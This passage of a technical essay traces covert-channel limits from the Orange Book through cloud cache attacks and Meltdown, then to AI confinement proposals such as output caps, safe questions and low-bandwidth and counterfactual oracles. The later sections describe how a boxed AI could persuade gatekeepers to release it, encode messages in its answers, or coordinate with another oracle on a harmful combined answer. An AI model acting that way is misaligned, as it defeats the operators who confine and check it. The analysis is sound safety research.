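Although the Orange Book did not ask developers to count aggregation, Gligor recommends it, particularly in the threat analysis for a site. (The same sum arises when an AI gives its answer in several parts.)

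A transient channel passes a fixed amount of data and then stops working. For example, a system might have a table with a million blank entries that any program can fill in but none can clear. A Secret program could signal one bit with each entry, by filling it or leaving it blank, and an Unclassified program could read up to a million bits. The channel would then be used up, so its average rate over unlimited time would be zero.

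Gligor explains that bandwidth calculations normally apply only to channels that can run indefinitely, but he considers transient channels relevant when they can carry a large volume of data. But his session key example suggests that a small leak can be just as serious, since a transient channel of only 64 bits would be enough to reveal the key.

### Proctor and Neumann's case for no channels at all

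A year before the guide appeared, *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* had rejected the idea that most installations could tolerate some rate of leakage. Proctor and Neumann argued that slowing a channel only makes the spy wait. Even at a millionth of a bit per second, the spy learns the answer to a yes-or-no question in about twelve days. They doubted that many security officers worry about how quickly secrets leak "instead of worrying about whether" they leak.

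They allowed two exceptions. A slow channel is tolerable if the data, such as some battlefield information, stops being secret before it can get out. It may also be tolerable if the owner can put a price on the data, because an attack might then cost more than it gains. They thought such pricing "foolish and perhaps illegal" for national security data. They suspected that the Orange Book accepted 1 bit per second as a concession to the poor state of the art, and feared that this tolerance had itself become a major threat.

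Proctor and Neumann trace most covert channels to systems that allocate resources according to current demand. They describe three alternatives, including static allocation, which gives each security level a fixed share, and manual allocation, which changes the shares only in response to something a Trojan horse cannot fake, such as a person logging in through a trusted connection.

Delayed allocation, the cleverest of the three, gives the processor at the end of each time slice to the lowest level that has a program ready to run. Secret programs get only the time that Unclassified programs leave unused, so nothing a Secret program does can slow an Unclassified one. Secret programs can tell how busy the lower level is, but information is allowed to flow from Unclassified to Secret. However, busy Unclassified programs can shut out Secret ones completely. An installation can prevent this by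 guaranteeing each level some time, but this makes the system less efficient.

A general-purpose processor would have to share everything in one of these ways, including memory, the bus and the time the operating system spends on each request. Proctor and Neumann doubted that anyone could build a practical processor that did this, so they wanted separate processors that shared only simple devices, mainly disk drives.

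Their shared disk drive works in fixed periods, each assigned to one security level. If that level has nothing more to read or write, a higher level may borrow the rest of the period. Before the period ends, the drive moves its arm to a position that the operator chose in advance, so the next user cannot tell where the arm has been. This would close Schaefer's disk-arm channel. Each level keeps its ordinary files on separate disks. The shared drive holds copies of lower-level files, which the Secret processors read and store on their own disks.

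The proposal is compatible with Gligor's view that the processor channel is unavoidable on shared hardware, because it removes the shared processor.

Unlike multilevel systems, the design did not let a low-level program get reliable confirmation that data it sent to a higher level had arrived, and it required people to take part in any declassification. Proctor and Neumann thought that many applications, "perhaps most", needed neither reliable confirmation nor automatic declassification. Moskowitz and Kang disagreed in 1994, writing that covert channels "can never be totally eliminated" from practical high-assurance systems. Their payroll example depends on the kind of confirmation that the design gives up. Neither pair measured how many users needed such confirmations. Nobody built the shared drive, so it was never established whether it would have been free of channels.

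### A channel with zero capacity that still leaks

If some channels were going to remain, engineers still had to decide how to judge them. Moskowitz and Kang argued that capacity was not enough, because it describes what happens to very long messages over a very long time. They gave an example of a channel without any noise in which each bit takes twice as long as the one before. The first bit takes 1 tick, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and n bits take 2ⁿ − 1 ticks in total. The capacity is the average rate as n grows without limit:

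C = lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0.

One channel has zero capacity, yet its first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. Another passes 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, but it would leak a 64-bit key in that first tick.

A channel that slows down more gently is a bigger threat. Suppose bit k takes k² seconds, so that the first bit takes 1 second, the second 4 and the third 9. (A system might behave like this if it made each delay longer than the last whenever a program triggered an error.) The total time for n bits is

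1² + 2² + ... + n² = n(n + 1)(2n + 1) / 6 seconds.

The average rate is n divided by this total time, or 6 / ((n + 1)(2n + 1)) bits per second, which also falls towards zero as n grows. But for n = 64 the total is 89,440 seconds, so a 64-bit key can be sent in about 25 hours.

The table compares these two channels, taking a tick as one second, with a steady channel of 0.001 bits per second.

| Message | Bit k takes k² seconds | Each bit takes twice as long as the last | Steady 0.001 bits per second |
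|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 67 minutes |
| 16 bits | 25 minutes | 18 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 64 bits | 25 hours | 585 billion years | 18 hours |
| Capacity | 0 | 0 | 0.001 bits per second |

The steady channel is the worst of the three by capacity, but it is by far the slowest way to leak 4 bits. The other two have the same capacity, although one leaks a key in about a day and the other would never leak one in practice.

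Moskowitz and Kang proposed adding a "small message criterion", which sets how much covert leakage of a short message a system may allow. Its three parts are the length of the message in bits, the time it takes, and its fidelity, or how accurately it arrives. A site with session keys might decide, for example, that no 64-bit message may get through in eight hours with more than a certain accuracy. The site could tighten the criterion for more sensitive data, and designers would use it together with capacity, which still suits large files.

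Moskowitz and Kang only sketched the proposal, giving no recommended values and no general method for checking a system against the criterion. They did not claim that the underlying idea was new, and cited comments by Robert Morris, the National Computer Security Center's former chief scientist. The later *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* keeps the distinction between systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information gets out and those that fail only if information flows fast enough, and uses it to challenge the habit of measuring every channel by its capacity.

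### The Common Criteria leave the number blank

The Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book, dropped the fixed rates but did not adopt a small message criterion. Version 2.0 came out in May 1998, and version 2.1 (1999) matched an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. The Common Criteria is partly a catalogue of security requirements. Whoever specifies a product, often its manufacturer, picks requirements from it and fills in the details.

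The Common Criteria catalogue has a family of requirements for controlling information flow. One of them limits the capacity of illicit flows to a maximum that the writer fills in. Stricter requirements in the family call for eliminating some or all kinds of illicit flow.

The version 2 series also kept a separate covert channel analysis, which was compulsory at the top three of its seven assurance levels. The developer had to search for channels wherever the product enforced a policy on information flow, estimate their capacity and describe the worst way to exploit each one. The Orange Book had set similar duties, but it also suggested limits. The 2005 draft of version 3.0 of the Common Criteria was meant to cut evaluation work that added little assurance. Version 3.1, published in 2006, had no separate covert channel analysis, and evaluators had to deal with covert channels as part of their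 general search for weaknesses.

Leaving the limit blank resolves Gligor's complaint, since one site can require 0.002 bits per second and another can accept 10,000. But it lets a manufacturer choose a limit that its product already meets, and customers can no longer assume that two products with the same rating leak at similar speeds. And because the requirement limits capacity, a product could meet it and still contain zero-capacity channels like those in the table.

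### How guessable the secret becomes

The small message criterion also has a weakness, as the k² channel shows. The channel passes only 43 bits in eight hours, so it would satisfy a rule against leaking 64-bit messages in that time. But a spy who has 43 bits of a 64-bit key needs to find only the other 21, and a computer could try all of their roughly two million possible values in seconds. The key's owner cares about how likely the spy is to guess the key, which the criterion doesn't measure.

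Geoffrey Smith, a computer scientist at Florida International University, built a measure on this idea in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009). Researchers had usually measured a program's leak by how much its output reduced an observer's uncertainty on average. Smith compared two programs to show how misleading an average can be. With a random 64-bit key, they work like this:

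- Program A prints the whole key if the key is divisible by 8. Otherwise it prints 1.
- Program B always prints the last 9 bits of the key.

A random key is divisible by 8 one time in eight. When it is, Program A reveals all 64 bits. Otherwise, Program A reveals only that the key is not divisible by 8, which is about 0.19 bits of information. The average leak is 64/8 + (7/8) × 0.19, or about 8.17 bits. Program B always leaks 9 bits, so it is slightly worse on average.

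But someone who sees Program A's output can guess the key on the first try about one time in eight, while Program B's output leaves 55 bits unknown, so a single guess succeeds about once in 36 quadrillion tries.

Smith's measure, min-entropy leakage, starts from the chance that an attacker's best single guess is right. Call this chance V before the attacker sees the output, and V′ afterwards, averaged over all the outputs that might appear. The leakage is

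log₂ (V′ / V) bits.

For both programs, V is 1 in 2⁶⁴. For Program A, V′ is about 1/8, or 1 in 2³, so it leaks 64 − 3 = 61 bits. For Program B, V′ is 1 in 2⁵⁵, so it leaks 64 − 55 = 9 bits.

| | Average leak | Chance of guessing the key in one try | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 8.17 bits | About 1 in 8 | 61 bits |
| Program B | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ | 9 bits |

Measuring capacity would have exposed the leak in Program A, because capacity is calculated for a sender who picks the inputs. A sender who used only multiples of 8 could get 61 bits through in one run. But capacity also fails as a measure if the program is changed slightly. Suppose it prints the key in a randomly chosen one-eighth of runs and a blank in the rest. Its capacity is then only 64/8, or 8 bits per run, yet the chance of guessing the key after one run is still about 1 in 8.

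A program with N possible outputs has a min-entropy leakage of at most log₂ N bits. Counting the possible outputs therefore gives an upper limit on what a single run can leak, even when the program's encoding and running time are unknown.

However, the measure covers only one guess. A program that prints all but the last three bits of the key leaks 61 bits, the same as Program A to the nearest bit. An attacker who gets eight guesses will always find the key from this program's output, but with Program A the chance stays at about 1 in 8. If the system locks the attacker out after one wrong guess, the two programs are equally dangerous.

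## Faster hardware and shared cloud computers since 2005

By 2009, when Smith proposed this measure, many companies were renting computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon. A provider divides each physical server into several virtual machines, as KVM/370 had done with a mainframe, and may rent them to customers who know nothing about each other. Each customer appears to have a separate computer, but customers on the same server share its processors, memory and internal wiring.

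### Rates between neighbours in a cloud

Some of these shared parts are very fast. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory on the chip, and a program can tell whether data is still there by timing how long it takes to read. Mullen's page channel on Multics relied on the same kind of delay, but between main memory and a disk. In 2005 Colin Percival built a channel through the innermost cache of an ordinary, undivided computer. *Hello from the Other Side* (Maurice, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports that he estimated its capacity at 400 kilobytes per second, or 3.2 million bits per second. That is 32,000 times the rate the Orange Book called "high".

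Clouds at first looked much safer. In 2009 researchers showed that a customer of Amazon's EC2 service could estimate where a target's virtual machine was running and then start machines of their own on the same server, as Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013), in *The Confinement Problem*, recount. But the cache channel these researchers built on EC2 carried only 0.2 bits per second. Wu, Xu and Wang (2012), in *Whispers in the Hyper-space*, point out that this was well below the 1 bit per second that the Orange Book found acceptable. A follow-up study by another team reached 3.20 bits per second, but 9.28% of the bits arrived wrong. If each bit has the same chance p of being flipped, the capacity is the raw rate multiplied by 1 − H(p), where

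H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

For p = 0.0928, H is about 0.446, which leaves 3.20 × 0.554, or 1.77 bits per second.

Noise from other customers seemed to explain the low rates. When a third virtual machine joined the server, the same team's laboratory channel slowed from 215 to 81 bits per second and its error rate rose from 5% to 28%. By the formula above, its capacity fell from about 152 bits per second to about 12. Wu and colleagues write that such results led many people to believe that covert channels could do very little harm in a cloud.

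But even at 0.2 bits per second, Millen's 512-bit key would leak in about 43 minutes. The Orange Book had also called for developers to determine a channel's maximum bandwidth. The published attacks show only the rates that particular teams reached, and the channels may be able to run faster.

Wu and colleagues soon exceeded those rates by using the memory bus instead of the cache, the kind of channel Hu had tried to suppress on the VAX. The channel carried 746.8 bits per second with 0.09% errors in their laboratory, and started at about 340 bits per second on EC2. After a dozen or so transmissions, EC2 began limiting the processor time of both virtual machines, and the error rate became unacceptable. With a slower, more cautious version, the team averaged 107.9 bits per second with 0.75% errors. The speed varied so much that some transmissions must have fallen below 100 bits per second.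 Even so, the average comes to more than a megabyte a day, which the team compared to tens of thousands of credit card records.

Five years later, Maurice and colleagues used the cache again and sent 45.25 kilobytes per second between two EC2 virtual machines without errors. That is 362,000 bits per second, more than 3,000 times Wu's rate. The virtual machines had to share a processor chip, but not a core (one of the chip's independent processing units). When the team ran other work on the server, the rate fell only to 34.27 kilobytes per second under the heaviest load, and the data still arrived intact. A load that heavy prevented the two sides from making contact if it was already running, but it could not stop a transmission that had begun. The team also used the channel for an ordinary remote login session, which would have disconnected at the first corrupted packet.

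### Meltdown

In all of these channels, a sender cooperates with a receiver, but an attack published in January 2018 needed no such cooperation. Operating systems rely on memory isolation, in which the processor prevents one program from reading memory that belongs to another program or to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, showed that an ordinary program could get around this isolation on many Intel processor designs going back to 2010.

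To save time, a modern processor starts on later instructions before it has finished checking earlier ones. If the program had no right to read something, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work has already changed what is in the cache. The program can detect that change by timing its own reads. The same program therefore acts as both sender and receiver, and the cache carries the secret from the discarded work to where the program can use it.

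On a desktop computer with a Core i7-6700K processor, Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory at 123 kilobytes per second with their most general method and at up to 503 with a faster one, with no more than 0.03% of the data wrong. They recovered passwords saved in a web browser. The attack also worked on rented servers at Amazon and DigitalOcean, where the team avoided reading other customers' memory. On servers divided into containers, where all customers share one kernel, it could read data from every other container on the machine. The team could not read kernel memory on the ARM and AMD processors they tried, though they thought a better version of the attack might succeed.

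The attack exploited no software bug, and the processors were following their published rules, because the discarded results never became part of their official state. A non-interference proof of the kind Goguen and Meseguer proposed could also miss the attack if it relied on those rules, which leave out the cache's effect on timing.

The following table compares the measurements with the Orange Book's line for a "high" rate, counting a kilobyte as 1,000 bytes.

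| Channel | Conditions | Bits per second | Compared with 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache, 2005 | One undivided computer; an estimate | 3,200,000 | 32,000 times |
| Cache, 2009 | EC2 | 0.2 | 1/500 |
| Memory bus, 2012 | Laboratory server | 746.8 | 7.5 times |
| Memory bus, 2012 | EC2, with processor time rationed | 107.9 | 1.1 times |
| Cache, 2017 | EC2, no added load | 362,000 | 3,620 times |
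| Cache, 2017 | EC2, heaviest load | 274,000 | 2,740 times |
| Meltdown, 2018 | Desktop computer, general method | 984,000 | 9,840 times |
| Meltdown, 2018 | Desktop computer, fastest method | 4,024,000 | 40,240 times |

At 503 kilobytes per second, Meltdown would take about four and a half hours to read all the memory of a computer with 8 gigabytes. At 100 bits per second, it would take twenty years. A strict rate limit would therefore have protected most of what was in memory, but not a saved password whose location the attacker had already found.

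Lipp and colleagues found that an existing patch called KAISER stopped the attack almost completely, although its designers had meant it for something else. Until then, operating systems had kept the kernel's memory in every program's address map, marked off limits. KAISER removes nearly all of that memory from the map, so the processor can't read it ahead of time. Windows, Linux and OS X all adopted versions of the patch.

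The software fix for Meltdown slows computers down. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) explains that the processor now has to change address maps every time a program calls the operating system, and again when the call ends. Intel promised new chips with a built-in defence. *Fallout* (2019), which describes another way for ordinary programs to read data that the kernel writes, questioned whether users of those chips could safely switch off the software fix.

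### Why the old figures aged

The Orange Book based its figure of 100 bits per second on the speed of the terminals of its day, and terminals that slow soon disappeared. The figure was also close to what a channel could achieve when programs had to take turns on one processor. On the computer that ran Secure Xenix, switching between programs took 6 milliseconds per exchange, so a sender and receiver passing one bit per exchange could not have exceeded 167 bits per second, even if everything else had taken no time.

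On a chip with several cores, the sender and receiver can run at the same time, so the processor doesn't have to switch between them. The delays the receiver measures are also far shorter. In the tests by Maurice and colleagues, its readings took between about 60 and 860 processor cycles, or less than a third of a microsecond on a 3-gigahertz chip. A bit on Secure Xenix's inode channel took 21 milliseconds, roughly 70,000 times as long as the slowest of those readings.

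This makes it much harder to slow a channel to an acceptable rate. With fuzzy time, the VAX kernel's predicted leak was about 50 bits per second, one-twentieth of the bus channel's original speed. The same reduction would leave the 2017 cache channel at 18,000 bits per second. Designers would have to slow that channel by a factor of 3,620 to reach 100 bits per second and by a factor of 362,000 to reach 1 bit per second. The operating system cannot simply delay each use of the channel, as was also true of the VAX's bus channel.

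### Old remedies on new processors

After Meltdown and the related Spectre attacks became public in January 2018, browser makers reduced the precision of the clocks that web pages can read, since a page's code comes from strangers and runs on the visitor's own processor. Some browsers also temporarily disabled a shared-memory feature that a page could have used as a makeshift clock. Reducing clock precision had the same weakness as fuzzy time, because it slowed leaks without ending them. If the clock ticks every 100 microseconds, a program may still detect a difference of 0.3 microseconds by repeating the action until the differences add up, which makes the leak a few hundred times slower.

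In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) consider it infeasible to keep attackers from learning the real time except in extremely constrained settings. They argue that an operating system should routinely keep programs from affecting each other's timing, just as it keeps them out of each other's memory. They built such a system on seL4, a small kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code matches its specification. An earlier proof had shown that programs cannot use any of the data seL4 handles as a storage channel, but it did not cover timing.

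The main technique, an old one, is to give each customer a separate share of the cache. The operating system cannot place data in the cache directly, but it chooses where the data goes in main memory, and that determines which part of the cache can hold it. Engineers call these parts colours. If a cache holds S bytes, each item has w possible places in it, and the machine allocates memory in pages of P bytes, the cache has S / (w × P) colours. A 2-megabyte cache with eight places and 4-kilobyte pages therefore has 64. If the operating system gives two customers memory of different colours, neither can push the other's data out of the cache.

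A typical innermost cache of 32 kilobytes also has eight places, and so only one colour. The cache can't be divided between customers, so the kernel has to empty it whenever it switches from one customer to another. Emptying takes longer if the cache holds a lot of modified data, so a Trojan horse could signal through the length of the pause. To prevent this, the kernel always waits until the slowest possible emptying would have finished. Lampson called this remedy enforcement.

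Ge and colleagues also give each customer a private copy of the kernel, because the code of a shared kernel leaves traces in the cache that could carry signals. They report that the full design closes timing channels as far as present hardware allows, with low overhead. It uses more memory, however, because customers can no longer share identical data.

The memory bus is the main gap. Ge and colleagues think it probably can't be closed on current hardware, and Intel's feature for limiting each core's share of the bus is too approximate to help. To confine an untrusted program, they assume that only one customer's programs run at any moment, however many cores the machine has. This leaves processors idle, as does the mode Gligor described for programs of different security levels, but a cloud business depends on keeping its processors busy.

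Their standard for a slow channel also differs from the Orange Book's. They expect a channel that works through interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its work) to have low bandwidth, since it could pass no more than a few bits at each switch between customers. If a kernel switched a hundred times a second and leaked two bits each time, the channel would carry 200 bits per second, twice the rate the Orange Book called high. Their design calls for closing this channel anyway.

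Researchers wrote in 2018 that existing methods could not prove the complete absence of timing channels in a realistic system. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) came closer by proving that an operating system kernel enforces time protection if it meets certain conditions. For example, the kernel's existing security proof must still hold when the model also records which memory addresses the kernel touches. The result also depends on the hardware behaving as the proof assumes, and Meltdown showed that processors can behave in ways their descriptions leave out.

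A customer can also avoid sharing. In January 2012 Amazon charged 23.5% more per hour for virtual machines on servers reserved for one customer, plus a flat fee of $10 an hour in each region. Wu and colleagues calculated that a customer with twenty small machines would pay 6.12 times more than usual. Most of that increase was the flat fee, so a customer with 500 machines would pay about 47% more at the same prices. Proctor and Neumann's separate computers could now be rented, but customers still had to decide whether the risk justified the cost.

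Wu and colleagues suggested a less burdensome option that resembles the Orange Book's auditing. Processors already count events such as cache misses, so a provider could watch for suspicious patterns and quietly move the virtual machines involved to separate servers. A false alarm would do little harm. Crowell and colleagues repeat an argument that providers have little incentive to do this, though only they have the means to detect such leaks.

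None of these remedies sets a maximum number of bits per second. The Common Criteria leave that figure to whoever specifies a product, and no large cloud provider appears to publish one. A provider would find it hard to guarantee a limit, because the highest known covert channel rate on EC2 rose more than a millionfold between 2009 and 2017.

### Whether operators can ignore these channels

Most cloud operators tolerate covert channels, with good reason. Ge and colleagues write that covert channels are "impossible to prevent" in a public cloud, because virtual machines can communicate with the outside world. A Trojan horse in a company's rented machine does not need to send signals through the cache if it can upload the files over the internet. Their design for clouds therefore concentrates on side channels, in which an honest program leaks a secret, such as an encryption key, through its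 normal operation. Gligor had made a similar point about ordinary computers.

The argument fails when the easier routes are closed, since a covert channel becomes more useful to an intruder as a company guards its network better. Wu and colleagues describe an intruder who has placed a program inside a company's systems but cannot get data out past the firewalls and traffic logs. A shared processor would let that program pass the data to another customer on the same machine, whose internet connection the company does not monitor.

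It also fails for systems built to confine untrusted software. Crowell and colleagues describe Storage Capsules, which let a person edit secret files on an operating system that may already be compromised. The software cuts off the network while the files are open and afterwards restores the machine to its earlier state. The secrets can leak only through covert channels or an attack on the small trusted layer underneath. Storage Capsules made one test task up to 38% slower and added several seconds whenever the user opened or closed the secret files, so users would have put up with a noticeable slowdown for protection that a fast enough covert channel could bypass.

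Finally, the argument assumes that the attacker already has a program with access to the secret, but Meltdown did not need one. Spectre, as Ge and colleagues explain, tricks the victim's own code into handling information and then sends it out through a covert channel. An operator who dismissed covert channels as a problem only for people with disloyal software would have left open the last step of attacks like these, which also work against people whose software is loyal.

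## Proposals to cap the output of a question-answering AI since 2012

Cloud researchers studied signals in shared hardware that were not meant to carry messages. Researchers who adapted Lampson's problem to AI worried more about the visible output. They imagined an AI far more intelligent than its users, confined to a secure computer and able only to answer questions, and asked what it could achieve through its answers.

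*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, describes an informal test of whether an AI could persuade people to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI confined to a box, while other people played gatekeepers who earned $10 if they did not let him out. He persuaded them to let him out in three of five games. Five games between humans are weak evidence about a superintelligent AI, but they suggest that text alone can be enough to persuade a gatekeeper.

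The companion paper therefore considers it very useful to throttle the AI's output, for example by allowing only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which limits each answer to log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits. Letting the AI give a probability to three significant figures would increase the risk, though people would need to ask fewer follow-up questions. There are 900 values from 0.100 to 0.999, so one such answer carries up to 9.8 bits. Finding the same figure through yes-or-no questions takes up to ten questions, which yield up to 10 bits in total.

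The companion paper makes a modest claim for the throttle, which is that the AI would need considerably longer to manipulate its users. The Orange Book made the same kind of claim for slow channels, and Proctor and Neumann's reply, that the spy only has to wait, applies here too. The companion paper also suggests other precautions:

- Reset the AI after each run, which makes some long-term plans impossible.
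- Ask only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, and thoroughly check a random sample of the answers. The sample must be drawn after the AI has answered, so that it cannot behave well only when someone is testing it.
- Put the same question to several differently built AIs that cannot communicate. A lie then works only if they all tell the same one.

### Safe questions

Yampolskiy, working from computer security, proposed a similar remedy at about the same time, in the paper where he named the AI confinement problem. He classified ways of communicating with an AI by how much information they share (summarized in Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*). He also proposed that people ask only "safe questions", meaning ones a human could answer without the AI's help.

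Yampolskiy's example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. The scientist thinks they are equally likely to work and asks the AI which to try first. Yampolskiy considered this safe because neither answer is more probable than the other, people could find the answer themselves, and the reply fits into one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. A bad answer would waste three years, and he concluded that the AI's help could only speed up the work, not change the outcome.

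That conclusion does not account for the possibility that nobody will develop the second cure if the first one works. An AI that knew one of the cures would cause serious harm decades later could recommend that cure with a single bit.

Few questions meet all of Yampolskiy's conditions, and a group of experts would have to review each one. People would probably most want a superintelligent adviser for questions they cannot answer themselves. In the version of the text on the IAI website, Yampolskiy considers long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes only to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

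### Confinement for testing

The 2017 guidelines expand on a 2016 paper in which Babcock and the same co-authors argued that careful teams would test a human-level AI extensively before using it. They see confinement as a temporary way to make such tests safe while researchers work on giving the AI good goals.

The guidelines sort confinement methods by how much they interfere with research. "Light" methods include firewalls and ordinary virtual machines. "Medium" methods interfere modestly, for example by preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. "Heavy" methods are meant to contain even a superintelligence. One such method lets the AI answer only a small number of yes-or-no questions and securely shuffles the answers before anyone sees them.

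The guidelines do not explain the shuffling, but it presumably stops the AI from encoding a message in the order of its answers. Ten yes-or-no answers in a predictable order can form any of 1,024 patterns, which is 10 bits. If the order is random, the AI controls only the number of "yes" answers, which has eleven possible values and carries at most 3.46 bits. However, an accomplice who knows which answer belongs to which question could restore the order and recover all 10 bits.

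Babcock and colleagues wanted the AI to be unable to send any message complex enough for social engineering. They left open how much information that would allow and called for research into the theoretical limits. They also doubted that many teams would accept heavy confinement, since it would put them behind their competitors, and warned that a researcher who found a restriction too awkward might break something essential to security to get around it. An output cap is easy to get around in this way because the researcher it inconveniences may also be able to raise it.

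### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke gave the idea its most exact form in 2017. They assume that the AI pursues whatever reward its designers define and would manipulate people if that brought more reward. Their low-bandwidth oracle works like this:

1. The operators write a list, L, of permissible answers, and the oracle must choose one of them.
2. They estimate K, the length in bits of the shortest message that could do serious harm, for instance by persuading someone to release the oracle. The list must be short enough that log₂ of the number of answers on it stays below K.
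3. The oracle's reward depends only on this one answer, so it gains nothing from influencing later questions.
4. The operators verify the answer before they ask the next question.

For example, if the operators put K at 20 bits, a list of 1,000 answers (about 10 bits) would leave a margin of 10 bits. The operators also have to consider the content of the answers, because a list of two carries only 1 bit but may be unsafe if one answer is "release the oracle".

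The third condition drew the most direct challenge. In a discussion under *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the first version, a reader asked whether he was just assuming that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong replied that because the designers define the oracle's reward, they can in theory construct an oracle that cares only about the current episode (the period in which it answers one question and receives its reward), and could also train it that way. This is a fair reply for a machine built to a specification, but it is less reassuring for a trained system, because rewarding a system for each answer separately doesn't prove that it has learned to care only about the current one.

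The abstract of that first version describes the problem in cryptographic terms. Alice wants answers from her oracle, but the oracle must not pass key information to Eve, an eavesdropper. The later abstract omits Alice and Eve and focuses on oracles that manipulate their users.

Both versions also describe a second design, the counterfactual oracle, which relies on how the oracle is rewarded instead of a cap. In a small, random share of cases, the system erases the answer before anyone reads it and later scores it against what turned out to be true. The oracle is rewarded only in these cases, so it answers as if nobody will read what it writes. It therefore has no incentive to manipulate readers, and its answers can be longer. But the design works only for questions whose answers the system can find out without the oracle, such as tomorrow's share prices.

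### Two oracles with five bits each

Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits, and the operators trust an oracle with no more than 5 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the remaining 5.

For instance, a laboratory might number its compounds from 0 to 1,023, using ten binary digits for each, and want to know which would make the best drug. The first oracle gives the first five digits, which narrow the choice to 32 consecutively numbered compounds, and the second gives the last five, which identify one of them. Compound 700 is 1010111100 in binary, so the two answers would be 10101 and 11100.

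Each oracle has 32 possible answers, all of which may be harmless on their own. The answer 10101, for example, reveals only that the compound's number lies between 672 and 703. But the two oracles' answers combine into 1,024 pairs, and an operator who has checked all 64 answers has not checked any of the pairs. If compound 700 looks like a good drug but is very dangerous, the pair that identifies it is harmful although neither half is. In terms of K, if the shortest harmful message is 8 bits long, each 5-bit answer is below the limit and the 10-bit pair is above it. This is the same problem as aggregation in operating systems.

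The oracles may also have a motive to produce the harmful pair. If their combined message would cause people to release them, both could collect far more reward than for a correct answer. They could do this without communicating if each could predict what the other would say.

Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy, the operators get the first half from one oracle, check it, reward that oracle and shut it down before asking the other oracle for the second half. The first oracle has received all the reward it can get before the message is complete, so it has nothing to gain from starting a dangerous one. The method fails if the operators cannot check the first half without the second, so the most suitable questions break down into small steps that people can verify one at a time.

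Being able to check the answers also affects how much the oracles help. Suppose one test can show whether a group of 32 compounds contains the right one, and another can show whether a single compound is the right one. Without the oracles, the laboratory needs up to 31 tests to find the right group and up to 31 more to find the compound, or 62 in all. With them, it needs two, one to check each answer. But if each oracle answered only yes or no, it would be no help with answers that can be checked this way, because testing one of two options already reveals which is right.

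### How much harm one answer can do

The cancer example suggests that even the strictest cap may be too loose. There is a limit to the damage, though, which depends on how dangerous the list is to begin with. Suppose there are N permissible answers, and let h₁, h₂, ..., h_N be the chance that each leads to harm. Picking an answer at random leads to harm with the average probability, h. The worst single answer cannot be more dangerous than all of them added together, so

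worst case ≤ h₁ + h₂ + ... + h_N = N × h.

A cap of b bits allows 2ᵇ answers, so a malicious AI can multiply the risk of a random choice by at most 2ᵇ.

If a random answer would do harm one time in a million, an AI choosing between two answers can raise the risk to at most one in 500,000, and one choosing among ten can raise it to at most one in 100,000. A 20-bit cap, which allows about a million answers, guarantees nothing. A cap also does very little if the initial risk is high. Suppose a bank asks which of two suppliers should provide its network equipment, and the AI knows that one supplier's equipment has a serious security hole. The AI can choose that supplier every time, while a coin toss would choose it half the time.

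A one-bit answer can do great harm, but only when a coin toss would also have been dangerous. The best reply to the objection is to make every answer on the list safe. People can read all ten answers on a list and ask what would happen if they followed the worst one, but they could not do this for every possible page of text. They will still miss harms they cannot foresee, such as the hole in the supplier's equipment.

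Schroeder de Witt makes a different argument about leaks, using Lampson's bill. He supposes that the customer can tell only whether the bill is roughly plausible, and that the service and its owner are both able to reason about each other. The customer can still limit the number of bits that escape. But the service can work out which single fact about her would be most damaging, and the owner can work out that the service would choose that fact. Neither has to tell the other what the signal is about, so the bill needs to carry only the value of the fact, which may be one bit. (Economists call a choice that people can coordinate on without communicating a Schelling point.)

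An ordinary program has no reason to prefer a customer's credit rating to a random scrap of her file. A capable AI might, so a limit on bits no longer implies a limit on harm. According to Schroeder de Witt, the inference from one to the other is valid if at least one of three conditions holds:

- the sender does not reason strategically;
- the two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact;
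- the channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains.

The last condition can be very strict. If 1% of patients have a certain diagnosis, learning whether a given patient has it provides only 0.08 bits on average, by the H(p) formula used earlier for noisy channels. A yes-or-no answer can carry twelve times as much. Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary capacity limits still work when the harm is spread over a large file, as with Gligor's satellite images.

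His note makes an argument but reports no experiment of its own. It cites research in which language models settled on the same obvious conventions without consulting each other, which makes the shared knowledge plausible. But the note also reports preliminary signs that their success depends on repeated contact and shared material. The argument also requires someone outside to receive the signal. If an AI's answers reach only the person who supplied the data, and that person doesn't repeat them to anyone, nothing leaks, though the AI could still manipulate that person.

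### Estimating K

The low-bandwidth oracle depends on an estimate of K, but there appears to be no published measurement of it, and one would be hard to design. If a test AI manipulates someone with a message of 50 bits, K is at most 50 for that person. If it fails, a more intelligent AI might still succeed with the same number of bits. Experiments can therefore lower an estimate of K but never establish that a given length is safe. Yudkowsky's games show only that, for the three people who let him out, K is no greater than the length of their conversations.

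K also depends on the situation. An answer that means nothing to a stranger might be a threat to someone whose secret it mentions, and a single "yes" can start a war if a general has asked whether to attack. Operators would need a new estimate of K for every kind of question and reader.

The operators could respond by leaving a very large margin. If a harmful message probably takes hundreds of bits and the list holds ten answers, it makes little difference whether K is 300 or 500. This is reasonable for questions where harm would take a long argument, but it doesn't help with the bank's suppliers, where K is 1. The limit would still be a matter of judgement, as the Orange Book's 1 bit per second was.

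### What a cap gives up

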